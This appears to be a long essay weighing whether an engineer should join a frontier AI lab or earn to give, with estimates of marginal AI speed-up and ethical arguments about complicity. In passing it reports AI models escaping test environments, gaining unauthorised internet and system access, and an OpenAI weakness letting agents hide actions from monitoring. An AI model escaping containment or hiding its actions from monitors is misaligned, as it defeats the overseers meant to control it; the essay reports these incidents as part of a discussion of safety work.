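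Progress at one lab also spreads to others. A published idea or a departing employee can help every competitor, and a strong new model may push the others to spend more. These effects would make the engineer's contribution larger than an estimate based on the lab's quarter share. But a rival may have been about to find the same thing, which would make the contribution smaller.

Whether the 3.7-minute gain lasts until AGI depends on why progress speeds up. If progress speeds up because better AI does more of the research, the speed-up also starts 3.7 minutes sooner, and so AGI does too. But if progress becomes ten times as fast because new chip factories open on a fixed date, the lab could have done the same 3.7 minutes of work in 22 seconds after they opened, so AGI arrives only 22 seconds sooner.

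A few minutes can still matter, because AGI would affect about 8 billion people. If it arrived 3.7 minutes earlier, they would together spend about 57,000 more years living with it. Those years could be good or bad, but an engineer who gives strangers' welfare a lot of weight can't dismiss the effect just because AGI's arrival shifts by only a few minutes.

The estimate also covers only speed. An engineer might change what a lab builds or how carefully it tests a model, and that could easily matter more than a few minutes' difference in timing.

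### One more person in AI safety

The safety field is much smaller, with only a few thousand full-time workers by the 80,000 Hours primer's estimate. Suppose there are 3,000, that a 1% increase in their labour raises safety progress by 0.3%, as at the lab, and that 80% of a new person's labour is net new. One more person then adds

(1 / 3,000) × 0.3 × 525,600 × 0.8 = about 42 minutes of safety progress a year

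This is about 11 times the 3.7 minutes for an ordinary lab worker, mostly because the safety field is smaller. If a lab with 5,300 people accounts for a quarter of frontier progress, the implied total is about 21,000 workers, seven times the assumed number in safety. With 6,000 safety workers, the figure would fall to 21 minutes, still nearly six times that for an ordinary lab worker.

The 80% is the most doubtful input. People who work on AI safety often care a lot about it and would not leave over a slight fall in pay, which puts the field in the same row as charities in O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's estimates. Some safety posts also need such unusual skills that they stay empty without the right person. But a nonprofit with a grant for exactly two researchers will hire only two, so taking one of those posts adds almost no labour. The newcomer's impact then depends on how much better they are than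 the person who would otherwise have been hired.

The comparison means that one person moves the safety field further than the capability field, relative to each field's present pace. It doesn't measure how much safety work can reduce the danger, so a minute of safety progress isn't equal to a minute of capability progress. If the safety field achieves little, even a large share of its progress would reduce the danger only slightly.

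### When AI does most of the coding

AI systems now do much of the work that labs once hired engineers to do. Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). From July through September, the company added over 45 times as much code per engineer per day as in 2024. An internal study found that, by August, AI agents directed by research staff were working 19 hours for every human hour (Financial Express, *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*).

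However, the amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers each made about 5.1 times as many code commits in May as in December 2025, but METR estimated that improvement in the company's models sped up by a factor of only 1.9. If a shortage of code had been the lab's main constraint, its models should have improved faster.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced changes estimated to need more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

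The 2% is weak evidence, because the first quarter of data covers only 101 working days and the share was 1% or below for the rest of 2025. Most of the rise came in 2026. Three-quarters of days in the latest quarter still involved less than 12 hours of estimated work. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time AI saves, because engineers without AI would not have written all the same code.

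AI help could raise or lower the value of one more engineer, depending on what limits the number of agents. Suppose first that a lab has plenty of computing power but too few people to direct the agents. A new engineer can then run as many agents as each colleague does. As one worker among 5,300, the engineer still adds 3.7 minutes of frontier progress. But if progress is 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's figure, those minutes equal about 7 at the old pace.

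Now suppose the lab already runs as many agents as its chips allow. A new engineer can get agents only by taking them from colleagues, so they add only their own hours. If agents do 19 of every 20 hours of work, and an agent's hour is as useful as a person's, the engineer's contribution falls from 3.7 minutes to about 11 seconds. If an agent's hour is only a tenth as useful, the contribution falls to 1.3 minutes instead.

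The researchers in Forethought's interviews would lean towards the second case. Most of them thought experiments would be the main limit even with unlimited AI labour, and one described a backlog of experiments already waiting for computing power. For small experiments, writing the code took most of the time. AI agents have presumably removed much of that delay since 2024, so large experiments would now be an even bigger share of what slows research down. The interviewers also assumed extra chips to run the AI workers, but at a real lab agents and experiments compete for the same chips.

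Several researchers thought better judgement could get more out of each experiment. One described projects that went wrong because somebody had misunderstood the question and noticed only when the results came in. As computing power gets scarcer, an engineer who prevents mistakes like that becomes more valuable, while one who mainly writes code becomes less valuable.

Anthropic's hiring fits this distinction. According to Financial Express, the share of junior employees among its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and about a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. But its technical staff kept growing. The company evidently thinks an additional senior engineer is worth paying for, though that may be because senior engineers bring in revenue, not because they speed up research.

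The example engineer has an $850,000 trading offer and so is probably not junior, but their value to a lab may not last. If AI research were fully automated two years into the job, which Wiblin thinks plausible, and people could no longer add anything, the engineer would contribute about 7 minutes of progress in total instead of 15. Before accepting, they could ask the lab how long its experiments wait for chips and whether its agents ever sit idle because nobody has time to direct them.

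## Whether the difference is good or harmful

The estimates so far measure how much one engineer speeds up AI, but not whether the engineer should want to. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill everyone could agree that an ordinary lab worker brings it 3.7 minutes nearer each year. They would still disagree about whether this is a benefit or a harm, and therefore about whether W is positive or negative in the sum for each job.

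### Four kinds of job

Whether the difference is good or harmful depends largely on what the engineer would do at the lab. Frontier labs employ capability and safety researchers, security engineers, and many people who build, sell and support products.

| Job | How it could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Finds ways to test, understand and control AI systems | Makes models easier to sell, or gives the company an excuse to train stronger ones |
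| Security | Stops thieves from copying a model and keeps AI agents inside their test environments | Lets the company go on training models it would otherwise have to hold back |
| Capability research | Brings the benefits of AI sooner, or keeps a careful company ahead of careless ones | Brings AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and pushes rivals to hurry |
| Product and support | Makes today's models more useful | Earns money for the next training run |

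The same work can be both good and harmful. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found, and resumed training on 1 October. The engineers who made those repairs reduced the chance of another escape and also made it possible to end the pause.

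An engineer's job can change after they sign. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that they came from teams that work to advance the frontier. A company could just as easily move people the other way, so the job title in the offer letter is only a rough guide to the work.

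### The case against joining

Some people in AI safety advise engineers to refuse every job at a frontier lab, including safety research. They rely on three claims: labs mainly speed up AI, no lab can yet make superhuman AI safe, and safety work inside a lab helps it build stronger models. An engineer who rejects any of these claims could still justify taking a safety job.

Labs publish safety research, but they put far more people and computing power into making models stronger. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally decided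 it was desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He thinks the company has significantly accelerated the race, partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He is one former employee and wasn't there for the early years he describes, but he has no obvious commercial reason to criticize a company he helped build.

People on both sides accept that nobody can yet make superhuman AI safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, doesn't think his new employer or anyone else has an adequate plan. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes the best plan he knows of as either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger in September 2026, key remaining staff publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing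 towards catastrophe, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

The claim about safety work is the most disputed. Its best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it made chatbots good enough to sell. Capability teams can also use tests for dangerous abilities as targets, and research into how models work internally could lead to cheaper ways to train them.

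Opponents of lab jobs also reject the usual reasons for joining anyway. They argue that an engineer who hopes to learn at a lab is probably already good enough to do research elsewhere, since labs hire so selectively. An engineer who hopes to warn the public may not see the most sensitive information, which goes to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance. A newcomer who hopes to steer the company would have to gain influence without adopting its outlook, and then push it to act against its commercial interests.

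Safety work can help on balance even if it speeds up AI. If a safety researcher speeds it up as much as an ordinary lab worker does, AGI arrives 3.7 minutes sooner for each year of work, and the whole safety field loses 3.7 minutes of preparation time. By the earlier estimate, that year of work also moves the field forward by 42 minutes, so the net gain is about 38 minutes.

That gain would disappear in either of two cases. First, AI might do much of the safety research just before AGI. If the minutes lost to the speed-up were more than about 11 times as productive as today's, the loss would exceed what the researcher had added. Second, most of the lab's safety work might not address the hard part of the problem. If only a twelfth of it helped, the researcher's contribution would shrink to 3.5 minutes, slightly less than the time lost to the speed-up.

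A capability researcher's job has no 42-minute gain to weigh against the loss, so by this estimate it is harmful unless faster AI progress is good in itself or the world is safer with this particular lab in the lead.

### Raising the odds from 20% to 20.01%

Defenders of lab jobs reply that a tiny improvement in the odds is worth a great deal. If the labs have a 20% chance of building a superintelligence that does what people want, a researcher who raises that to 20.01% saves 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive now.

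Opponents reply that an engineer who joins a lab leaves nonprofit researchers less time to find a way to make superintelligence safe. Suppose those researchers would have an 80% chance of succeeding if they had enough time. If the engineer's joining lowered that chance by just 0.0025 percentage points, the loss would cancel the gain from joining.

That figure is correct if the two efforts are independent and one success is enough. The extra 0.01 points at the labs then matter only in the 20% of cases where the nonprofits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. A loss of 0.0025 points at the nonprofits matters in the 80% of cases where the labs fail, so it lowers the overall chance by the same 0.002 points.

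But one success isn't enough if it comes too late. A nonprofit that finds the answer after a lab has built a hostile superintelligence has helped nobody, so it makes more sense to ask who finishes first. If q is the chance that the labs do, then

chance of success = q × 20% + (1 − q) × 80%

With q at 90%, this comes to 26%. Raising the labs' 20% to 20.01% adds 0.009 percentage points, and q would have to rise from 90% to 90.015% to cancel that. An ordinary lab worker brings AGI forward by about 15 minutes over four years. If the nonprofits are equally likely to finish at any time in a ten-year period, those 15 minutes raise q by about 0.0003 percentage points, roughly a fiftieth of the rise needed.

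A safety researcher who speeds up AI no more than an ordinary colleague does would therefore do good on balance if they raised the labs' odds by even 0.0002 points. The original argument's figure of 0.01 points is optimistic but not absurd, since it implies that 1,000 such researchers would raise the odds by ten points.

The main disagreement is over whether an extra researcher raises the labs' odds of success at all. Opponents think those odds are far below 20% and that more staff would barely change them. If success needs a theory that nobody has, and labs will build superintelligence before anyone finds it, the researcher adds nothing and even 15 minutes is a loss. Others expect the solution to look like today's work of training models, watching how they behave and correcting them. Current models mostly follow instructions, but they flatter users, and people still trick them into breaking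 their rules. Nobody knows how well these methods will work on systems smarter than the people checking them.

Defenders add that a lab needs its own safety researchers to apply outside findings. Opponents reply that capability engineers could follow a complete method if one were published. They probably could, but researchers have so far produced only partial findings, and applying those requires someone who knows both the research and the lab's models.

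### What a lab job makes possible

Some safety research is hard to do outside a frontier lab. Testing whether an unreleased model hides its abilities requires access to the model and often a lot of computing power. Researchers inside a lab can also get their results used more easily. Their managers have the job of arguing for the work, although they may lose, whereas an outside researcher has to hope that someone at the lab will read it, believe it and change how the company trains its models. This advantage matters more if AGI is near, because outside ideas then have less time to reach the labs.

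On the other hand, many of the ideas that labs use began outside them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to do harm. Outside evaluators can also contradict a lab in public, which its own staff often can't. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Labs also get many more applicants for safety jobs than they can hire, so if an engineer turns one down, the next candidate may be nearly as good.

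The broader argument is that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made this case in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin. He is married to Anthropic's president and warned listeners that he wasn't neutral. He thinks a leading company can make safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, attract staff by being responsible so that rivals must compete on responsibility too, and tell the world what its models can do. He compares this to a campaign that got food companies to promise cage-free eggs much faster than campaigners could change the law. That campaign worked because the change was cheap, so the comparison supports his argument better for cheap safety measures than for expensive ones such as long pauses.

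Karnofsky also considers what would happen if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers want to win and would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress but thinks the world would be worse off overall. His prediction of a slight slowdown is hard to reconcile with Zarkesh's belief that Anthropic significantly accelerated its rivals, which implies that they would have moved noticeably more slowly without it.

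Carlsmith is more pessimistic about the technology than most people who accept such jobs. He thinks it has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from developing superintelligence now. Still, he believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to study frightening behaviour in its models, share the evidence and support good regulation. He is wary of relying on the company to do these things when they would badly damage its business. He also points out that any comparison with a world without Anthropic has to include the other useful work its staff would do.

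His most important claim for the engineer is that a job can be good even if the employer isn't. As a first approximation, employees strengthen whatever their company does. Suppose a lab does 1,000 units of harm a year and its 5,300 employees contribute equally, at about 0.19 units each. A safety researcher who also prevents half a unit of harm prevents more than they contribute. The same reasoning applies to a security engineer who stops a theft. It does little to justify a capability researcher's job, because that work is what makes the company harmful.

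A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that he had ignored working against the companies, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith supports limits on AI development, and he thinks people inside a lab can advance them by sharing evidence of danger. But a lab job could do some good and still do less than lobbying would have, and he admits that much of his own uncertainty is about what else he could be doing.

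### If faster AI is good in itself

To someone who expects AGI to be safe, capability work can look very beneficial. About 60 million people die each year, or more than 100 a minute. If AGI could prevent all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, an ordinary capability engineer who brought it 3.7 minutes nearer with each year of work would save about 420 people a year, which few careers match.

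Even a very small increase in the risk of human extinction can outweigh the 420 lives saved. The world's population is about 19 million times that number, so the engineer does net harm if those 3.7 minutes raise the risk by more than 1 in 19 million. Similarly, about 0.75% of the people now alive would die because of a year's delay, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

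An engineer who puts the total risk at 0.5% should welcome faster progress, because even if a delay removed all the danger, more people would die during it than it would save. If the risk is 10% or more, a three-year delay could easily be worth it, even though 2.25% of people alive would die in that time. Carlsmith thinks that even entirely selfish people would be better off if superintelligence came at least a few years later. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay, since extinction would prevent their lives, while a delay would only postpone the benefits.

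In the essay covered by WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls for slower progress but rejects a halt, partly because of AI's "great benefits" and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Delay reduces risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer and if more reckless developers don't move ahead. An engineer could therefore want the whole industry to slow down and still think it would be harmful for one company to slow down alone.

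### What the labs did in 2026

Much of this depends on how labs behave when safety puts them at a disadvantage, and on whether their staff can change that behavior. Opponents of lab jobs can point out that Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. One executive said it made no sense for the company to bind itself "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company had revised the new version four more times by July.

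A promise that the company can rewrite is a poor reason to join a lab. But the change is weak evidence about employees' influence, because some safety-minded staff may have agreed that a pause by one company would achieve little.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Their safety teams had failed to prevent the escapes, though nobody knows how many more there would have been without those teams. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI also paused frontier training in August and shifted resources to safety. The company acted after an incident, so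 its response is weak evidence about whether warnings from staff would have been enough.

Coxon may have had more influence by leaving than he had as an employee. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. Public attention to AI risk then surged, and within days the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #81* (2026). People probably listened because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the summer's escapes had already alarmed the public, and several researchers who had resigned with similar warnings before him got much less attention. Someone who joins a lab planning to resign publicly will probably get much less attention than Coxon did, too.

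Other employees pushed for change from inside. OpenAI's Jasmine Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab staff. OpenAI later fired her and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three believe the company punished them for safety advocacy, while OpenAI accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes credited them with central roles in OpenAI's biggest recent safety developments. If that is right, individuals could contribute to safety there, but they could also lose their jobs suddenly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time because he thought the industry's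 safety culture was inadequate, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that objections from staff work because companies fear losing people they need. His example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. It would have let only the US commerce secretary, acting through a single court, halt dangerous training. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limited the powers of US states. Wiblin thinks further pressure from staff could improve the draft, but notes that the secrecy made it very hard for anyone to object earlier.

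The best evidence for the value of a careful company came in November, when Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a substantial sacrifice in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which counts against the argument by opponents of lab jobs that the company couldn't hold back a model for long without losing its investors, though one day's price may reflect other news.

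Six weeks is a small loss given how much Anthropic has sped up. If it stopped completely for six weeks and then resumed at 1.9 times its old pace, as METR estimates, it would catch up with where the old pace would have taken it within seven weeks of resuming.

We also don't know whether employees caused the delay. Suppose it slowed the whole frontier by a quarter of the six weeks, and the petition caused a tenth of that slowdown. Each signer would then have slowed AI by about 1.1 minutes, nearly a third as much as an ordinary lab worker speeds it up in a year. If Amodei would have done the same without the petition, the signers didn't slow AI at all.

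### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that adding up consequences, as the engineer has done so far, could miss something important. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described a choice much like the engineer's. George, a chemist with poor health and small children, badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

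A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, seems bound to tell George to accept the job, since his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams thought George should refuse, and he objected even more to the idea that accepting was obviously right. On that view, George's deepest commitments are one more preference to weigh against everyone else's, and he is as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself. Williams held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that a person who must drop any commitment whenever total welfare requires it has lost their integrity.

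A careful engineer who takes a capability job to keep out a more eager one is in George's position. Judged by consequences alone, the plan works only if the lab has a fixed number of posts. Suppose the engineer would do 10 units of capability work a year and the rival 11. If the number of posts is fixed, taking the job reduces the total by one unit. But if each entrant creates half a new job, the earlier formula gives 10 − 0.5 × 11, so the engineer adds 4.5 units. A consequentialist who thinks capability work is harmful should then advise the engineer to refuse, as Williams would.

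Safety research is less like George's job because its purpose is to prevent the harm, but it can still strain a person's integrity. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was proud of his work there, but when he resigned in February 2026 he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", Global News reported. He didn't claim in his letter that the job did harm. Williams would still have seen a reason to leave if staying meant acting against what Sharma cared about most.

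Consequentialists have several replies to Williams. George's misery is itself a consequence, and an unhappy chemist may do little to slow the laboratory and may soon leave. Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a consequentialist needn't calculate at every step, because people with firm commitments often do more good than people who reconsider each choice. And integrity alone doesn't make a commitment worth keeping. If a safety job would prevent many deaths, the people at risk could fairly ask why an engineer's strong feeling against working on frontier AI should decide the matter. Williams himself didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting the other one, and Williams was inclined to think that he should.

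The complicity objection concerns what the engineer takes part in, regardless of how much difference their work makes. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that one crew made almost no difference to the destruction. He holds that people who intentionally join a collective wrong share responsibility for it anyway. If building AGI now is such a wrong, a capability engineer shares responsibility for it even if they speed it up by only a few minutes. Product staff also share some responsibility because they knowingly help fund the project.

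Safety researchers are harder to judge. A doctor in a prison that mistreats its inmates keeps people alive but also helps the prison keep running. Most of us wouldn't blame the doctor for taking the job, but we would expect them to refuse certain orders and speak up about what they see. By the same standard, a safety researcher could work at a lab they think is dangerous but shouldn't sign off on a test they think is unsound.

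Consequentialists can explain part of the wrong without appealing to complicity. If thousands of engineers together create a large risk, each creates a small one, and a small risk to 8 billion people is serious. Consequentialists disagree with Kutz when a person's presence makes things better, because they would then approve of taking part, while someone moved by complicity may still refuse.

Another test is to ask what would happen if everyone who thinks like the engineer made the same choice. Karnofsky accepts this test for problems like littering but not for AI, because too many developers would carry on. Carlsmith gives a similar answer. But the test can favour joint action even when one person's refusal is useless. If a tenth of all frontier staff resigned together, they might noticeably slow the labs, even though a single resignation barely slows one.

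Carlsmith has a reasonably strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows may permissibly work for a harmful institution that they can improve, though he doesn't claim to have settled the question. An engineer who shares that intuition can weigh the lab's safety job against the trading offer in the ordinary way. If the lab offers capability work to an engineer who thinks such work is a wrong they mustn't join in, the break-even multiple is irrelevant, because no rise in the share price would make the job acceptable.

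## Taking the higher pay and giving it away

An engineer who turns down the lab for the trading firm can still affect how AGI goes by giving some of the higher pay to people who work on safety. How much good this does depends on what the money would fund and who else is already giving.

### MacAskill's argument

William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) is the best-known academic defence of earning to give. MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could earn $50,000 a year as a charity doctor in a poor country or $150,000 in a lucrative career. If she takes the second job and gives away two-thirds of her pay, she still has $50,000 a year to live on.

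He offers four arguments that Sophie should take the lucrative job. The first is the difference in pay, since her $100,000 a year would pay for two charity doctors instead of one. The second is that money is fungible, so she can send it to the best charity she knows of, whereas an employee has to work where there is a vacancy. The best health programmes in poor countries produce about 60 times as much benefit as the median one for the same resources. The third is uncertainty. Over 30 years Sophie will probably change her mind about which causes matter most, and she can redirect a donation more easily than a career. The fourth is replaceability. If she didn't become a doctor, the next candidate would do most of the work she would have done, but whoever took her place in the lucrative career would probably give away very little.

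MacAskill multiplies these effects. He supposes that a typical graduate could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done there would have happened anyway. Earning to give then does 2 × 10 / 0.5 = 40 times as much good as joining that charity. Most of that comes from the factor of ten, which does not apply to anyone who could already work directly on the cause they think best.

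### When the well-paid job does harm

MacAskill also makes the bolder claim that people can often do more good by donating what they earn in a morally controversial career than in a harmless one that pays less. His examples include petrochemicals, the arms industry and some kinds of finance. Capability work at a lab could be another, if someone took the job to give away the shares.

The obvious objection is that it seems wrong to harm some people in order to help more, just as a surgeon may not kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. A defender of earning to give through corporate law, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center (2013), thought this was a better objection than the claim that donors do more harm than good overall.

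MacAskill thinks the comparison with the surgeon fails if nobody ends up worse off, or if the harm is a side effect Sophie foresees but doesn't intend. The first condition holds if an oil company would otherwise hire somebody who caused at least as much pollution, because Sophie then harms no one by taking the job and her donations help some people. The second matters for a trader whose speculation makes wheat prices less stable, since she may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. If she does less damage than the replacement, MacAskill compares her to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, her donations have to do much more good than her trading does harm, because causing a death seems worse than failing to prevent one.

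His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than someone else would have and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews.

The first condition is harder to meet than MacAskill suggests, because on average an extra applicant leads a lab to do somewhat more capability work. An engineer who thinks capability work endangers everyone would have to rely on the second condition.

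MacAskill grants that integrity may give Williams's George a reason to refuse the weapons job. But many people have no deep commitment against the industry that would pay them most, and others misread their commitments. A campaigner who opposes oil companies only because she cares about the climate could take an oil job if her donations helped the climate more than her work harmed it. Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill sees this as a sign of integrity.

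### Replies to MacAskill

The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn't work* objects that the replaceability argument sets no limit on what a person may do, since a drug dealer can also say that somebody else would take over the business. MacAskill excludes such "reprehensible" careers, partly because a morally sensitive person couldn't bring themselves to pursue one, and because doing so would damage the reputation of giving. The piece replies that many people who do terrible things think well of themselves, and that bankers don't have a good reputation either.

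In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer boundary. Contract killing violates someone's rights directly, while a trader causes harm only indirectly, through a system many people share. The author replied with a hypothetical case in which ten killers each give the victim a dose of poison too small to kill by itself. The case shows that having a small share in a harm doesn't excuse someone who intends it, but most traders don't intend any harm, so Chappell's boundary mostly holds.

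The author also noticed that donors can count the lives they save more easily than the harm they do at work, and may therefore overestimate their net benefit. *Show me the harm* roughly estimated how damaging finance would have to be to outweigh gifts to effective charities, and found that it was unlikely to be that damaging. This is less reassuring for someone who gives to AI safety, because nobody can count the lives saved by a safety grant.

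Another objection is that earning to give could suit each activist but leave their movement without organisers if many did it. In *Debate between 80,000 hours and a socialist*, the socialist argues that one activist has little chance of changing society, but that a movement needs committed activists and can't easily replace them. MacAskill concedes that not everybody should earn to give, since somebody has to do the charity work, so the choice depends on whether money or people are scarcer at the time.

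By 2015 MacAskill recommended earning to give only for a "small proportion" of people. Effective altruist organisations were telling him they were shorter of talent than of money. Todd (2017) was more cautious about harm than MacAskill had been, and concluded that taking a directly harmful job for the greater good is a mistake in the vast majority of cases.

### What each offer could give

Sophie had to choose between a job that would make her a rich donor and one with a modest salary. The example engineer, however, would be well paid in either job, and some labs add to their employees' donations.

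Mint, citing CNBC, reports the terms of Anthropic's scheme. People hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each. These terms may not apply to someone who joins after the listing, so a candidate should get their own terms in writing.

Suppose the example lab offers the less generous terms and its share price doesn't change. Over four years the engineer gives $0.3 million of shares, the lab adds $0.3 million, and charities receive $0.6 million. The engineer keeps $2.1 million. A trading engineer who kept the same amount could give $1.3 million.

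If the shares end up worth m times their starting value, the two routes send equal amounts to charity when

0.6 × m = 3.4 − (1.2 + 0.9 × m)

so m = 2.2 / 1.5, or about 1.47. Charities would then receive $0.88 million either way. The next table shows how much depends on the match. All amounts are before tax.

| Terms | Lab route gives | Engineer keeps | Trading route gives | Multiple at which they are equal |
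|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of shares, no match | $0.3 million | $2.1 million | $1.3 million | 1.83 |
| A quarter, one-to-one match | $0.6 million | $2.1 million | $1.3 million | 1.47 |
| Half, three-to-one match | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | $1.6 million | 0.73 |

With the one-to-one match and a constant share price, the trading route leads to $0.7 million more in donations than the lab route. This holds however much the engineer keeps, provided that the lab engineer gives at least the matched quarter. On the terms for early staff, the lab route would lead to more donations even if the shares lost a quarter of their value.

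The 1.47 multiple leaves out what the next candidate would have given. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in the scheme. If the runner-up had a 50% chance of giving on the same terms, and half of the engineer's labour is net new, the lab route adds only $0.45 million. The average trader probably gives a much smaller share of their pay, so nearly all of the trading engineer's $1.3 million is additional.

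The multiple also doesn't account for when the shares do well. In the earlier example, the lab's shares rose fivefold if AGI arrived safely and halved if it didn't arrive. If they halve, the engineer gives $0.3 million to charity by working at the lab and $1.75 million by working in trading. So an engineer at the lab gives least when safety work still has time to help. The largest donations come after AGI has arrived, when safety work may be too late.

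Neither engineer is certain to give as planned. MacAskill discusses would-be donors who fail to get or keep the high-paying job, burn out because they hate it, or pick up their colleagues' values and stop giving. He suggests announcing the plan publicly or signing a legally binding deed. If the trading engineer gave $325,000 in the first year and had an assumed 80% chance of continuing each year after that, the expected total would be about $0.96 million instead of $1.3 million.

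### The donation test

Giving does more good than working when

money given × good done per dollar > good done by the person's own work

A lab engineer can also donate, so the money on the left should be only the extra amount that the trading job lets someone give, here $0.7 million.

How much good a donated dollar does depends on what a researcher costs. The AI Security Institute's top advertised salary was a little under $200,000. Suppose a safety nonprofit pays $250,000 a year for each researcher, including office costs and benefits. The table uses the earlier estimates that one more person adds 42 minutes of safety progress a year, and that four years of lab work lose 15 minutes to faster AI. It assumes a constant share price and a one-to-one match.

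| Route, over four years | Own safety work | Safety work funded | Time lost to faster AI | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research at the lab | 168 minutes | 101 minutes | 15 minutes | 254 minutes |
| Capability work at the lab | None | 101 minutes | 15 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Trading firm | None | 218 minutes | None | 218 minutes |

The trading job does about 0.86 times as much good as the lab's safety job, far from MacAskill's factor of 40. It does much more good than the capability job. An engineer who thinks faster AI is harmful therefore has little reason to take capability work to donate the shares, unless the shares rise a lot.

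The first and last rows are close enough that small changes would reverse their order. The trading job would add more if a researcher cost less than about $192,000 a year. It would also add more if the lab had plenty of good applicants. If only a fifth of the engineer's labour were net new, instead of four-fifths, the lab's safety job would add 128 minutes and the trading job would still add 218.

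If good researchers are scarce, the lab job has the advantage instead. For example, if the nonprofit can only find researchers half as productive as the engineer, the trading job's contribution falls to 109 minutes, while the lab job's falls only to about 203.

### Whether money or people are scarcer

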